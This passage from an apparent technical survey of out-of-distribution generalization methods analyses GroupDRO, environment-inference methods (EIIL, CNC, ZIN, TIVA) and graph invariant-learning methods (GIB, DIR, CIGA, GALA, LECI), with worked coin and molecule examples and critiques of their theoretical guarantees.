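minimize over f: the largest of the risks R_1(f), …, R_m(f).

GroupDRO minimizes the worst group's risk. Chen and colleagues incorrectly describe it as minimizing the gap between that risk and the average risk. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by a label and a spurious attribute, so waterbirds photographed on land form one group. Defining groups this way requires more knowledge than an environment label, and Qiao and Low (2024) note in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that this group information is generally harder to obtain.

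GroupDRO minimizes the worst group's risk, which is the same as minimizing the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups. If a test environment draws a share q_g of its examples from each group g, the risk there is the weighted average q_1·R_1(f) + … + q_m·R_m(f). This average cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the examples come from the worst group. If E_all contains only these mixtures, GroupDRO satisfies this report's definition of an OOD guarantee. The ten-row table lists GroupDRO as "N/A" because E_all is wider there.

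The coin example shows how much the choice of groups matters. S again differs from the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, and C differs from it 25% of the time in both.

| Groups | Rule with the lowest worst-group error | Its worst training error | Its error if S is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two environments | Predict S | 20% | 90% |
| The four combinations of Y and S | Predict C | 25% | 25% |

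Mixing the two environments can only produce error rates for S between 10% and 20%, so the test environment is a new group outside these mixtures. Mixing the four combinations can produce any error rate for S. This works because under PIIF, C depends only on the label within each combination, and the environment changes only how common the combinations are.

Under FIIF with noisy labels, the same four groups are not enough. S is now a noisy copy of C, and the environment also changes how often C equals 1 within each group. Among examples with Y = 1 and S = 0, C equals 1 in 25% of cases if S differs from C with probability 0.1, but in 96% of cases if that probability is 0.9. With squared loss and training on only the first environment, GroupDRO's optimal prediction when C and S are both 1 is about 0.55, whereas the invariant predictor outputs 0.75. If the environment can flip S at any rate,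 the worst-case loss is 0.23 for GroupDRO and 0.19 for the invariant predictor. Both still assign the same classes, so only GroupDRO's predicted probabilities are worse.

GroupDRO can lack a guarantee where ERM has one. Vuong and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers predictors with the lowest possible risk in every training environment, but GroupDRO minimizes only the highest of these risks. Suppose the labels in one environment are so noisy that no rule has an error below 25%, while another environment has four equally common inputs with noiseless labels. A rule that is wrong on one of the four inputs also has an error of 25% there, so it can be an exact solution of GroupDRO. In a test environment that contains only that input, the rule is always wrong. ERM would learn all four inputs, because any avoidable error raises its average loss.

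### The reweighting algorithm and its convergence

Sagawa and colleagues train GroupDRO by giving each group a weight and repeating these steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

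Groups with high losses gain weight and so have more influence on the model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the algorithm converges. After T steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by an expected amount of at most

2m·√(10·(B_Θ²·B_∇² + B_ℓ²·log m) / T),

where the three constants B limit the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Four times as many steps halve this limit. The result does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

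Convexity also determines whether fixed group weights could replace the changing ones. If the loss is convex, the GroupDRO solution is a minimizer of the weighted average of the group losses for some fixed weights, although finding those weights is no easier than solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist if the loss is non-convex.

### Why GroupDRO needed strong regularization

The mixture argument concerns the true risk of each group, but training minimizes the loss on a finite sample. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A large network can memorize the whole training set. It then has almost no training loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO, and the choice between them hardly matters.

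Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by using an unusually strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
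|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When a network cannot fit all the training data, the objective determines which errors remain. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%, while GroupDRO's was 97.5%. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, although the two still differed by 15 points in the smallest group. Adding a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, makes training focus more on small groups. This raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

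Qiao and Low found a similar dependence on training time after replacing 25% of the training labels in Colored MNIST with incorrect ones. GroupDRO at first memorized the wrong labels more slowly than ERM because it concentrates on the worst group. But its objective does not penalize memorization, and after 20,000 steps it had memorized the wrong labels about as much as ERM had, whereas IRM with a strong penalty largely had not.

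CNC pursues the same worst-group accuracy as GroupDRO, but without group labels.

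## Methods that are not given environment labels

Of the methods for vector data in the ten-row table, only EIIL and CNC need no environment labels. Both begin by training an ordinary model and depend on it having learned the spurious feature. EIIL then uses the model's predictions to split the training data into artificial environments, and CNC uses them to choose which examples to compare.

### EIIL splits the data against a reference model

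Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, train EIIL in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjust the probabilities until the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Keep the split fixed, and train a new model on it with a method that needs environments, such as IRM or GroupDRO.

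In the PIIF coin example, suppose the reference model's prediction is always S. The split in step 2 then puts the examples whose label equals S in one environment and the rest in another. S always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second, while C matches it 75% of the time in both. The split therefore provides IRM with strong evidence against S and none against C.

Creager and colleagues prove that, when the label and the spurious feature are binary, splitting by agreement with S maximizes the difference in average label between environments at the same output of the reference model. This difference is 1, compared with only 0.1 for the two original environments of Colored MNIST when the reference model predicts from colour. IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, although the gap is within the reported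 variation.

The proposition concerns the split and does not bound the final model's worst-case risk, which depends on the method in step 3. The experiments use two inferred environments. In the linear classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, two environments are enough for IRM only if there is a single spurious dimension.

Other splits can also reach the maximum difference. If one environment contains all the examples with label 1 and the other all those with label 0, the average labels differ by 1 whatever the model predicts. This split is useless, because C then violates the invariance condition as badly as S does. The IRMv1 penalty is better than the proposition's measure for choosing between these splits, because for a reference model that repeats S with a confidence equal to its accuracy, the penalty is zero under the split by label and positive under the split by agreement.

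The ten-row table lists EIIL under PIIF, and the coin example shows why FIIF is harder. Under FIIF, if S differs from C 10% of the time, C matches the label in 96% of the examples where S does, but in only 25% of the others. Splitting the examples by whether S matches the label therefore makes C, the invariant feature, look unstable too.

Even under PIIF, the result depends on what the reference model has learned. If it outputs C instead of S, step 2 splits the data by whether the label equals C. C then always matches the label in one environment and never in the other, while S is equally reliable in both, so IRM discards C, the feature it should keep.

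Creager and colleagues produced this failure by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training data, so ERM should prefer colour to shape only when label noise exceeds 15%. With noise above 20%, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was programmed to predict from colour, so the reference model caused the failure, not the later steps.

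On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for GroupDRO with true group labels. The inferred environments were more useful when Creager and colleagues did not fully train the reference model. They suspect that ERM learns easy features such as the background first.

### CNC contrasts examples that a first model confuses

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, also start with ERM. They use a strong weight penalty or early stopping so that the first model does not memorize the labels. They then train a second network on small batches, each built around one example, the anchor:

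- The positives have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model.
- The negatives have a different class but the same prediction.

Suppose the first model classifies photographs by their background, and the anchor is a cow on grass. The positives are then cows on sand, and the negatives are camels on grass. A contrastive loss pulls the anchor's representation towards the positives and pushes it away from the negatives, so a representation based on the background has a high loss. An ordinary classification loss trains the network at the same time.

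The theory behind CNC uses the groups of GroupDRO, which combine a class with a spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within each class and with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·L·D + M·√(8·log(m/δ)/n).

D, the alignment loss, is the average distance between the representations of two same-class examples from different groups, measured for the pair of groups where this average is largest. B, L and M are upper limits on the weights of the final layer, the slope of the loss and the size of the loss, respectively. The class has m groups, and the smallest contains n training examples.

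The proof pairs every example in one group with every example in the other. The losses of the two examples in a pair differ by at most B·L times the distance between their representations, so the groups' average losses differ by at most B·L·D. The square-root term accounts for the difference between a group's loss in the sample and its true loss.

This result is weaker than an OOD guarantee. It bounds a gap, not the loss itself, so a network that gives every image the same representation satisfies it perfectly. It also requires at least one training example from every group and does not cover spurious values absent from training.

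The square-root term can also be large. For the 56 images in the smallest training group of Waterbirds and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73·M, where M is the largest possible loss. The proof also treats the network as fixed before the sample is drawn, although CNC trains it on that sample.

One experiment shows that alignment does not explain all of CNC's success. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss on CelebA, the alignment loss fell by 14%, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 88.8% to 85.9%. Pushing the negatives away evidently matters, and the theorem does not cover that part of the method.

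CNC needs reasonably good guesses of the spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by giving CNC the true colours and then replacing some of them at random. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with the true colours, 76.5% with 1% replaced, 61.3% with 10%, and 53.2% with 25%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the first model's predictions matched the spurious attribute for 94.7% and 84.0% of the images. If a first model recognized the animal instead, CNC would pair examples that differ in the animal and train the second network to ignore it.

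### Two worlds with the same pooled data

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for such assumptions. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows this with graphs made of two pieces, here called A and B. The two classes are equally likely, and each piece indicates one of them, sometimes wrongly. The table shows how often each piece is wrong in two possible worlds.

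| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: A is invariant | A 20%, B 10% | A 20%, B 30% | A 20%, B 20% |
| World 2: B is invariant | A 10%, B 20% | A 30%, B 20% | A 20%, B 20% |

In the pooled data from either world, both pieces are right in 64% of the examples, only A is right in 16%, only B is right in 16%, and both are wrong in 4%. Anyone with the environment labels can see which piece has a constant error rate. An algorithm without the labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it has no basis for returning different predictors.

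The loss can be severe. Suppose that at test time the spurious piece is wrong 80% of the time, while the invariant piece is still right 80% of the time. Averaged over the two worlds, A and B are wrong as often as they are right when they agree, and each is right equally often when they disagree. Every predictor therefore has an average accuracy of exactly 50% across the two worlds, so no matter how much training data it has, it does no better than guessing in at least one of them.

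The argument is simpler with equal error rates but does not depend on them. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already described two datasets in which shape and colour have different pooled error rates. In both, shape disagrees with the label in 25% of the pooled data and colour in 15%. Shape is invariant in the first dataset, Colored MNIST. Colour is invariant in the second, MCOLOR, where the error rate of shape is 20% or 30%, depending on the environment. Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and measured accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature is wrong 90% of the time.

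| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The spurious feature is the better predictor in both training environments of Colored MNIST and the worse one in both training environments of MCOLOR. ERM prefers the feature that predicts better in the pooled data, so it chooses correctly only on MCOLOR, while EIIL rejects that feature and so chooses correctly only on Colored MNIST. An assumption that one kind of feature always predicts better must therefore also specify which kind.

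Lin and colleagues' general theorem extends this to any pooled distribution from an SCM of this type in which the label has spurious features. For any such distribution, another SCM produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. This other SCM exists because a joint distribution does not fix the order in which its variables arose. Drawing any chosen set of features first, then the label given those features, and then everything else can produce the same distribution.

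### Auxiliary variables in place of labels

The theorem applies to data that contain only inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments on the basis of Z alone. With w as the shared classifier and w_k as a separate classifier for environment k, the objective is to

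minimize over Φ and w, and maximize over ρ and w_1, …, w_K: R(w∘Φ) + λ·Σ_k [R_k(w∘Φ) − R_k(w_k∘Φ)].

R is the average loss on all the data, and R_k is the part of it that comes from environment k. Each bracket is how much the loss from environment k would fall if that environment had its own classifier. If Φ contains only invariant features, using separate classifiers does not reduce the loss.

Suppose that in world 1 of the two-piece example, Z is the date, the data from environment 1 come from odd days, and the rest come from even days. The table gives the cross-entropy losses in bits.

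| Pieces used | Loss with one classifier | Saving from separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.722 | 0 |
| B | 0.722 | 0.047 |
| A and B | 0.539 | 0.035 |

Any positive λ makes A preferable to B. But using both pieces lowers the loss by 0.18 bits, so A alone is best only if λ is above about 5.2. In world 2, the same dates would lead ZIN to choose B.

ZIN identifies the invariant features under two main conditions:

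- Once the invariant features are known, Z says nothing more about the label, however ρ divides the data.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes how the feature predicts the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when Φ selects from a list of given features, and they extend the result to linear mixtures but not to general nonlinear representations. They also show that the conditions are necessary for ZIN. It drops an invariant feature if the first condition fails and, under a further assumption, keeps a spurious one if the second fails. Another algorithm with different assumptions might still succeed when these conditions fail.

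One of the technical assumptions in ZIN's theorem rules out FIIF. It requires every feature to add information about the label beyond what the other features provide, but under FIIF, S adds none. A column for SCM support should therefore list ZIN under PIIF, even though neither model appears in the theorem's two main conditions.

The first condition fails if ρ can depend on the label, because the environments then contain information about the label. Lin and colleagues show that ρ can depend on the label when each training example gets its own freely chosen probability, as in EIIL. EIIL can still succeed when its reference model is suitable, as on Colored MNIST, but ZIN's theorem does not cover it.

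In a simulation with a time stamp as Z, the invariant feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the spurious one about 85% of the time on average. In the worst test environment, accuracy was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, and 16.8% for EIIL.

Choosing Z requires causal knowledge, because Z must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. Lin and colleagues tried two choices for classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, which contain information about land cover. In a second task, predicting whether a celebrity is smiling, gender is the spurious attribute. ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation, such as "young" or "eyeglasses", to 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given the gender labels.

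### Finding the auxiliary variable inside the input

Testing ZIN's first condition requires knowing the invariant features. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a testable condition. Its method, TIVA, looks for a part of the input that is independent of the label and uses that part as Z.

The justification has two steps. First, a variable that is independent of the label cannot be a direct or indirect effect of it. This step assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies. Second, any variable that is not an effect of the label is independent of it given the label's direct causes, which are the invariant features here. Tan and colleagues prove that TIVA identifies the invariant features if the input contains variables that are independent of the label and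 if splitting the data by those variables exposes every spurious feature.

This assumption excludes some features that reveal the environment. If one country has mostly cows and another mostly camels, a mark in the photograph that reveals the country is not independent of the label. TIVA could not use the mark, but ZIN could if the animal's shape accounts for the whole difference in labels between the countries.

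Learning Z from mixed inputs is also riskier than selecting it from a list. In the two-piece example, A and B agree in 68% of the graphs of each class, so their agreement is independent of the label. But A matches the label in 94% of the graphs where they agree and in 50% of the others, so splitting by agreement would make the invariant piece look spurious. The theorem avoids this by selecting whole variables and assuming faithfulness, but a neural network that computes its own Z could find this kind of combination.

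### Matching, coarser labels and user context

*Feature Matching Intervention* also uses a first model that has learned the spurious feature. It trains this model by ERM and then takes a subsample in which half the examples in each predicted class have label 0 and half have label 1. In this subsample, the label is independent of the first model's predictions, so a second network must learn to predict it from another feature.

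The paper proves that the second network is optimal in the worst case if the first model relies on the spurious feature and some further assumptions hold. But the proof begins with the claim that the lowest possible error in every environment equals the label noise rate. The PIIF coin example contradicts this, since S is wrong only 10% of the time while the label noise is 25%. Colored MNIST has the same structure, so the theorem does not explain the method's success there.

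That success depended on the training environments. With colour error rates of 10% and 20% in training and 90% at test time, accuracy was 57.9%, against 10.0% for ERM. With rates of 20% and 90% in training and 10% at test time, accuracy was 27.0%, against 49.9% for ERM. Colour is wrong in 55% of the pooled training data in the second case, so it barely predicts the label. ERM is then more likely to use shape, which the matching removes.

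The paper offers a test of whether the first model has learned a spurious feature. The test compares how the labels relate to the model's predictions in the training data and in a labelled sample from another environment, such as 200 coloured digits. Checking the method's main assumption therefore requires data from a second environment, although using the method does not.

Other methods use information from a second dataset. *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* assumes that data for the task itself come from one domain, but that data for a coarser version of the task come from several. For example, photographs labelled by dog breed might come from one country, while photographs labelled only "dog" or "cat" come from several. The method still needs environment labels, but only for the coarser dataset, which may be easier to collect.

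Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) study recommender systems in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*. They prove that different divisions of a user's preferences into stable and environment-sensitive parts can fit the same records equally well, however many records there are. To identify the environment-sensitive part, they assume that observed facts about the user vary enough and determine the distribution of the hidden environment, that this distribution belongs to a restricted family, and that preferences depend on each other through polynomials. Their bound on risk applies to the average case, not the worst case, and only for user facts that occurred in training.

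### What "environments known: No" leaves out

| Method | Assumption that replaces the labels | Can the pooled training data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | The reference model relies on the spurious feature | No |
| CNC | The first model's predictions follow the spurious attribute, and every group occurs in training | No |
| ZIN | Z adds nothing to the invariant features but exposes every spurious one | No |
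| TIVA | Part of the input is independent of the label and exposes every spurious feature | Only the independence |
| Feature matching | The first model relies on the spurious feature | No |

A method with a "No" under "environments known" may still depend on knowledge of how environments differ. If it also has a "Yes" for its guarantee, Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that some assumption must distinguish the invariant features from the spurious ones. EIIL has both labels, but its row doesn't show that assumption. On MCOLOR, where the assumption is false, EIIL was 62 points less accurate than ERM.

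The entry also covers only training. For CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. Computing that accuracy requires group labels, so their experiment needed them even though EIIL's training algorithm did not.

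## Graph methods: GIB, DIR, CIGA and later work

GIB, DIR and CIGA, the three graph methods in the ten-row table, also train without environment labels. Each uses one neural network to select part of a graph and another to predict the class from that part.

### Molecules as graphs

Suppose the task is to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein, and a small cluster of atoms, called a functional group, determines whether it binds. The functional group is the invariant subgraph, G_c. The rest of the molecule is the spurious subgraph, G_s, which includes the scaffold, the framework of rings that carries the functional group. If a laboratory tests many variants of one successful scaffold, the scaffold predicts binding in that laboratory's data but may not elsewhere.

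Chen and colleagues stress that graphs can shift in many ways, including in size, density and node features, and that a graph's structure may follow FIIF while its node features follow PIIF. Their theorem covers each model separately, though they expect most of their analysis to extend to mixtures.

Chen and colleagues object that environment labels for graphs require expert knowledge. Gui and colleagues reply that simple rules often supply them. The benchmarks they cite group molecules by scaffold, number of atoms, or assay (the laboratory test that produced the measurement). A program can compute the first two from the molecule. Gui and colleagues concede that such labels may be inaccurate, but found them useful in experiments.

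### GIB and the price of compression

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, developed the version of GIB that the ten-row table cites. A different method of the same name compresses learned node representations and does not select a subgraph. The objective of Yu and colleagues is to

maximize over subgraphs G_sub: I(Y; G_sub) − β·I(G; G_sub).

I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits of information A gives about B. The first term rewards a subgraph that predicts the label, and the second penalizes one that keeps much of the original graph's information. If a deterministic rule selects the subgraph, the second term is β times the subgraph's entropy.

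Neither term is easy to calculate, so the ordinary classification loss replaces the first. To estimate the second, the mutual information between a graph and its subgraph, an additional network learns to distinguish true pairs of a graph and its subgraph from mismatched pairs. This network trains for several steps before each update of the selector, which gives every node a probability of belonging to the subgraph. Another loss favours connected subgraphs.

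Yu and colleagues designed GIB to explain predictions and remove noise, and proved nothing about new environments. In one test, they added 30% more edges to a set of molecules. GIB kept 49% of the real edges, and 69% of the edges it kept were real, compared with 77% if it had kept every edge. Good predictions therefore did not require reconstructing the molecules accurately.

The table's entry "Yes, FIIF" therefore comes from Chen and colleagues. They argue in their appendix that, under FIIF, the label is independent of S given C, so an information bottleneck is a natural way to look for G_c. This is an argument by analogy, not a theorem about graph networks. The closest proved result, for IB-ERM, covers linear classifiers and requires S to be a noisy function of C.

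GIB can select the wrong subgraph even when S is a noisy function of C. Suppose there are eight equally common functional groups, four in each class, and two scaffold types, and the scaffold type matches the class in 95% of molecules.

| Selected part | Information about the label | Entropy | GIB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional group | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 − 3β |
| Scaffold | 0.71 bits | 1 bit | 0.71 − β |

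If β is above about 0.14, the scaffold scores higher. A guarantee would need a rule for choosing β, and the right value depends on entropies that nobody knows in advance. IB-ERM avoids this problem by minimizing entropy only among the predictors with the lowest possible error.

Chen and colleagues write the objective with β = 1. No subgraph can then score above zero, because a subgraph cannot carry more information about the label than about the graph that contains it. The empty subgraph scores zero, and the functional group can match it only if the label determines the functional group, so each class must have only one. Gui and colleagues criticize GSAT, a later bottleneck method, for making the same assumption, because a class can contain several kinds of invariant subgraph.

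### DIR and swapped subgraphs

DIR, short for discovering invariant rationales, creates its own interventions. Its selector splits each training graph i into an estimated invariant part and a remainder. DIR then joins the invariant part of graph i to the remainder of graph j and gives the new graph the label of graph i. From n training graphs, this can produce n² combinations. As Chen and colleagues restate the objective, DIR minimizes

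the average risk over the inserted remainders + λ·(the variance of the risk between them).

If the split is correct, this is a sensible test of invariance, because attaching different scaffolds to one functional group should not change the prediction. But the test relies on the selector it is supposed to train, which is why Chen and colleagues say DIR has no guarantee.

In their 2023 paper on environment augmentation, Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if DIR's selector mistakes the scaffold for the invariant part. Suppose that the functional group disagrees with the label in 25% of the molecules, and the scaffold in 10% or 20%, depending on the environment. DIR then keeps each scaffold with its label and swaps the functional groups at random, which destroys the invariant relation and preserves the spurious one. In the new graphs, the functional group disagrees with the label 50%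 of the time, while the scaffold still disagrees only 15% of the time on average.

The variance term is zero for both splits, because a classifier that uses only the selected part has the same risk whatever the remainder is. The average risk is 25% for the correct split and 15% for the reversed one, so DIR's objective favours the reversed one.

This example follows PIIF, whereas DIR was designed for FIIF. Under FIIF, the functional group predicts at least as well as the scaffold, so the correct split cannot score worse for this reason. The two splits can still score equally, for example if every binding molecule in the training data has one scaffold and every other molecule has another. Because of such ties, the "necessity" that Gui and colleagues credit to DIR falls short of the sufficiency that an OOD guarantee needs.

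### CIGA's two objectives

CIGA stands for causality inspired invariant graph learning. Chen and colleagues begin with the goal that they would pursue if they had environment labels. With Ĝ_c for the selected subgraph, it is to

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), subject to: Ĝ_c is independent of E.

Without labels, they replace the constraint with a comparison between graphs of the same class. Two molecules that bind to the protein should resemble each other in their functional groups more than in their scaffolds, especially if they come from different environments. Let G̃ be another training graph with the same label as G, and let G̃_c be the subgraph selected from it. The first version, CIGAv1, is to

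maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), subject to: Ĝ_c maximizes I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs of size at most s_c.

The conditional mutual information in the constraint measures how much one selected subgraph reveals about the other beyond their common label. The limit s_c is the size of the true invariant subgraph. Without this limit, selecting the whole graph would be a solution.

CIGAv2 replaces the size limit with a role for the remainder, Ĝ_s. It is to

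maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y), subject to: Ĝ_c maximizes I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y), and I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y).

The new term rewards the selector for leaving spurious parts in the remainder, where they help predict the label. The inequality is meant to keep the functional group out of the remainder.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that every exact solution of either problem is optimal in the worst case. It assumes the following:

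- The data follow the FIIF or PIIF equations, and the environment does not affect C.
- The generation of the graph is invertible, so that G_c reveals C, and the whole graph reveals G_c and G_s.
- Every training environment supplies the same number of graphs.
- For CIGAv1, every invariant subgraph has the same known size, s_c.
- H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y), which means that the invariant factor varies no more within a class than the spurious factor does.

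### Where the assumptions enter the proof

The proof for CIGAv1 has four steps:

1. C determines the label, and G_c reveals C because generation is invertible. No subgraph can therefore be more informative about the label than G_c, although others may be equally informative.
2. Because the environments have equal sizes, a subgraph that is most informative in the pooled data is also most informative in each environment.
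3. Suppose that a solution contains a spurious part. Because the size is fixed, this part has taken the place of some invariant part.
4. Given the label and the environments, the spurious part reveals nothing about the other graph, so including it does not raise I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y). Losing the invariant part lowers it. The supposed solution therefore violates the constraint.

Step 4 has a gap because CIGA draws the second graph at random from the same class. The two graphs are therefore independent given the label, in their functional groups as well as their scaffolds. This makes the conditional mutual information zero for every selector, so the constraint excludes none of them. The step would work if the two graphs always had the same value of C, as in MatchDG's perfect matches. But a class can contain several functional groups, and CIGA has no information about which graphs share one.

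The proof for CIGAv2 assumes that H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y) and concludes that C is at least as informative about the label as S. It equates I(C; Y) with H(Y) − H(C|Y), but the correct expression is H(Y) − H(Y|C). The two expressions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the functional group (C) has two types and disagrees with the label in 25% of the molecules. The scaffold (S) also has two types, each with eight equally common variants, and disagrees in only 10%. Within a class, the functional group has 0.81 bits of entropy and the scaffold has 3.47, so the assumption holds. Yet the functional group provides 0.19 bits of information about the label, while the scaffold provides 0.53.

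This mistake is harmless if labels have no noise, because C then determines the label and nothing can be more informative. Step 2 also works for environments of any size if labels have no noise, but with noise, even equal sizes are not enough. In the first world of the two-piece example, piece A is wrong 20% of the time in both environments, while piece B is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. B is more informative in one environment and A in the other, so neither is best in both.

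Gui and colleagues found that the last step for CIGAv2 relies on another unstated assumption, that moving a spurious part into the selected subgraph removes all of that part's information from the remainder. This can fail if the spurious parts depend on each other, which is likely because the same environment influences all of them. For example, suppose the scaffold contains two marks that always appear together. The marks disagree with the label in 20% of molecules, and the functional group disagrees with it in 10%.

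| Selected subgraph | I(Ĝ_c; Y) | I(Ĝ_s; Y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional group | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Functional group and one mark | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The remainder loses no information when one mark moves out of it, because the other mark provides the same information. CIGAv2 therefore selects the subgraph that contains a spurious mark. Without label noise, the two selections would tie, and one of the exact solutions would still be wrong.

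More fundamentally, the theorem does not require the training environments to differ. Suppose that all binding molecules in training share the same functional group and scaffold, all other molecules share a different functional group and scaffold, and all these parts have the same size. Every assumption in the list holds, with H(C|Y) = H(S|Y) = 0. But the functional group and the scaffold could swap roles without changing the data, and selecting the scaffold solves both versions of CIGA exactly. Theorem 3.1 is therefore false as stated, and the "Yes" in CIGA's row needs further conditions.

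### What CIGA's training loss prefers

In practice, CIGA's selector scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed share of the total. Chen and colleagues chose this share by validation performance and used the same one for CIGAv2, even though its objective has no size limit. They replaced the conditional mutual information with a contrastive loss that makes the representations of selected subgraphs similar within a class and different between classes. CIGAv2 also trains a classifier on the rest of the graph, but that classifier's loss counts only where the selected subgraph predicts better than the rest does.

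The contrastive loss distinguishes between subgraphs because it also compares graphs from different classes. If a subgraph with two forms disagrees with the label in 20% of the graphs, two graphs of the same class have the same form 68% of the time. If it disagrees in 10%, they have the same form 82% of the time. The loss therefore favours the subgraph that is more reliable in the pooled data, whether or not it is invariant.

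For two such pieces, CIGA succeeds when the invariant piece is more reliable than the spurious one. But in that case, an ideal ERM classifier predicts the class that the invariant piece indicates whenever the two disagree, so it assigns the same classes as a classifier that uses the invariant piece alone. CIGA is more useful if a graph contains several weak spurious pieces that could together outweigh the invariant one.

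### GALA and its assistant model

In 2023, the first author of the CIGA paper led the work on GALA, short for graph invariant learning assistant. The paper, by Chen and colleagues, limits CIGA to the case H(C|Y) < H(S|Y). If the inequality is reversed, CIGA selects the spurious subgraph. The paper proposes two assumptions as the minimum for learning invariant subgraphs without environment labels:

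- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious subgraph, there are two training environments in which it predicts the label differently, while the invariant subgraph predicts it in the same way.
- Variation consistency: H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in every training environment.

Variation sufficiency supplies the condition missing from CIGA's theorem. Variation consistency is meant to exclude data such as the two-piece example, in which the invariant and spurious pieces are equally reliable when the environments are pooled. Its literal wording allows this example because the two pieces have different error rates within each environment. According to the accompanying explanation, the same piece must be more reliable in every environment.

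GALA is meant to work whichever piece that is. It first trains an assistant model, usually by ERM, that should rely on the spurious subgraph. It then divides the training graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly, and trains a selector and a classifier. GALA chooses which selected subgraphs to compare using CNC's rule that subgraphs should be similar if they have the same class but different assistant predictions, and should differ if they have different classes but the same prediction.

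Suppose the scaffold is wrong in 10% of the graphs and the functional group in 20%, and the assistant predicts from the scaffold. Two graphs of the same class with different predictions always have different scaffolds, but they have the same type of functional group 68% of the time, so comparing them favours the functional group.

If the functional group is more reliable than the scaffold, however, the assistant can rely on it instead, and the same comparison then favours the scaffold. Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant would learn both features in this case, so the comparison would still favour the invariant subgraph. But with two binary pieces, the best assistant's class predictions depend only on the more reliable piece.

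GALA's two assumptions do not determine which piece to keep. The GALA paper states that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, who compared Colored MNIST with MCOLOR. But when both datasets are reduced to two bits with independent errors, they satisfy both assumptions and their pooled data are identical, even though their invariant features differ. No algorithm that sees only the pooled data can therefore succeed on both.

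GALA's theorem also assumes that the size of the invariant subgraph is known. The assistant produces two sets of graphs, and the theorem requires that, given the label, the most predictive spurious parts in one set be independent of those in the other. In effect, the guarantee depends on the assistant having separated the spurious variation, much as EIIL depends on its reference model.

### LECI's two independence conditions

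LECI, the method of Gui and colleagues, uses environment labels. Its name stands for label and environment causal independence, and it looks for a split of the graph that satisfies two conditions:

- The selected subgraph is independent of the environment, which keeps spurious parts out.
- The remainder is independent of the label, which keeps invariant parts from being left behind.

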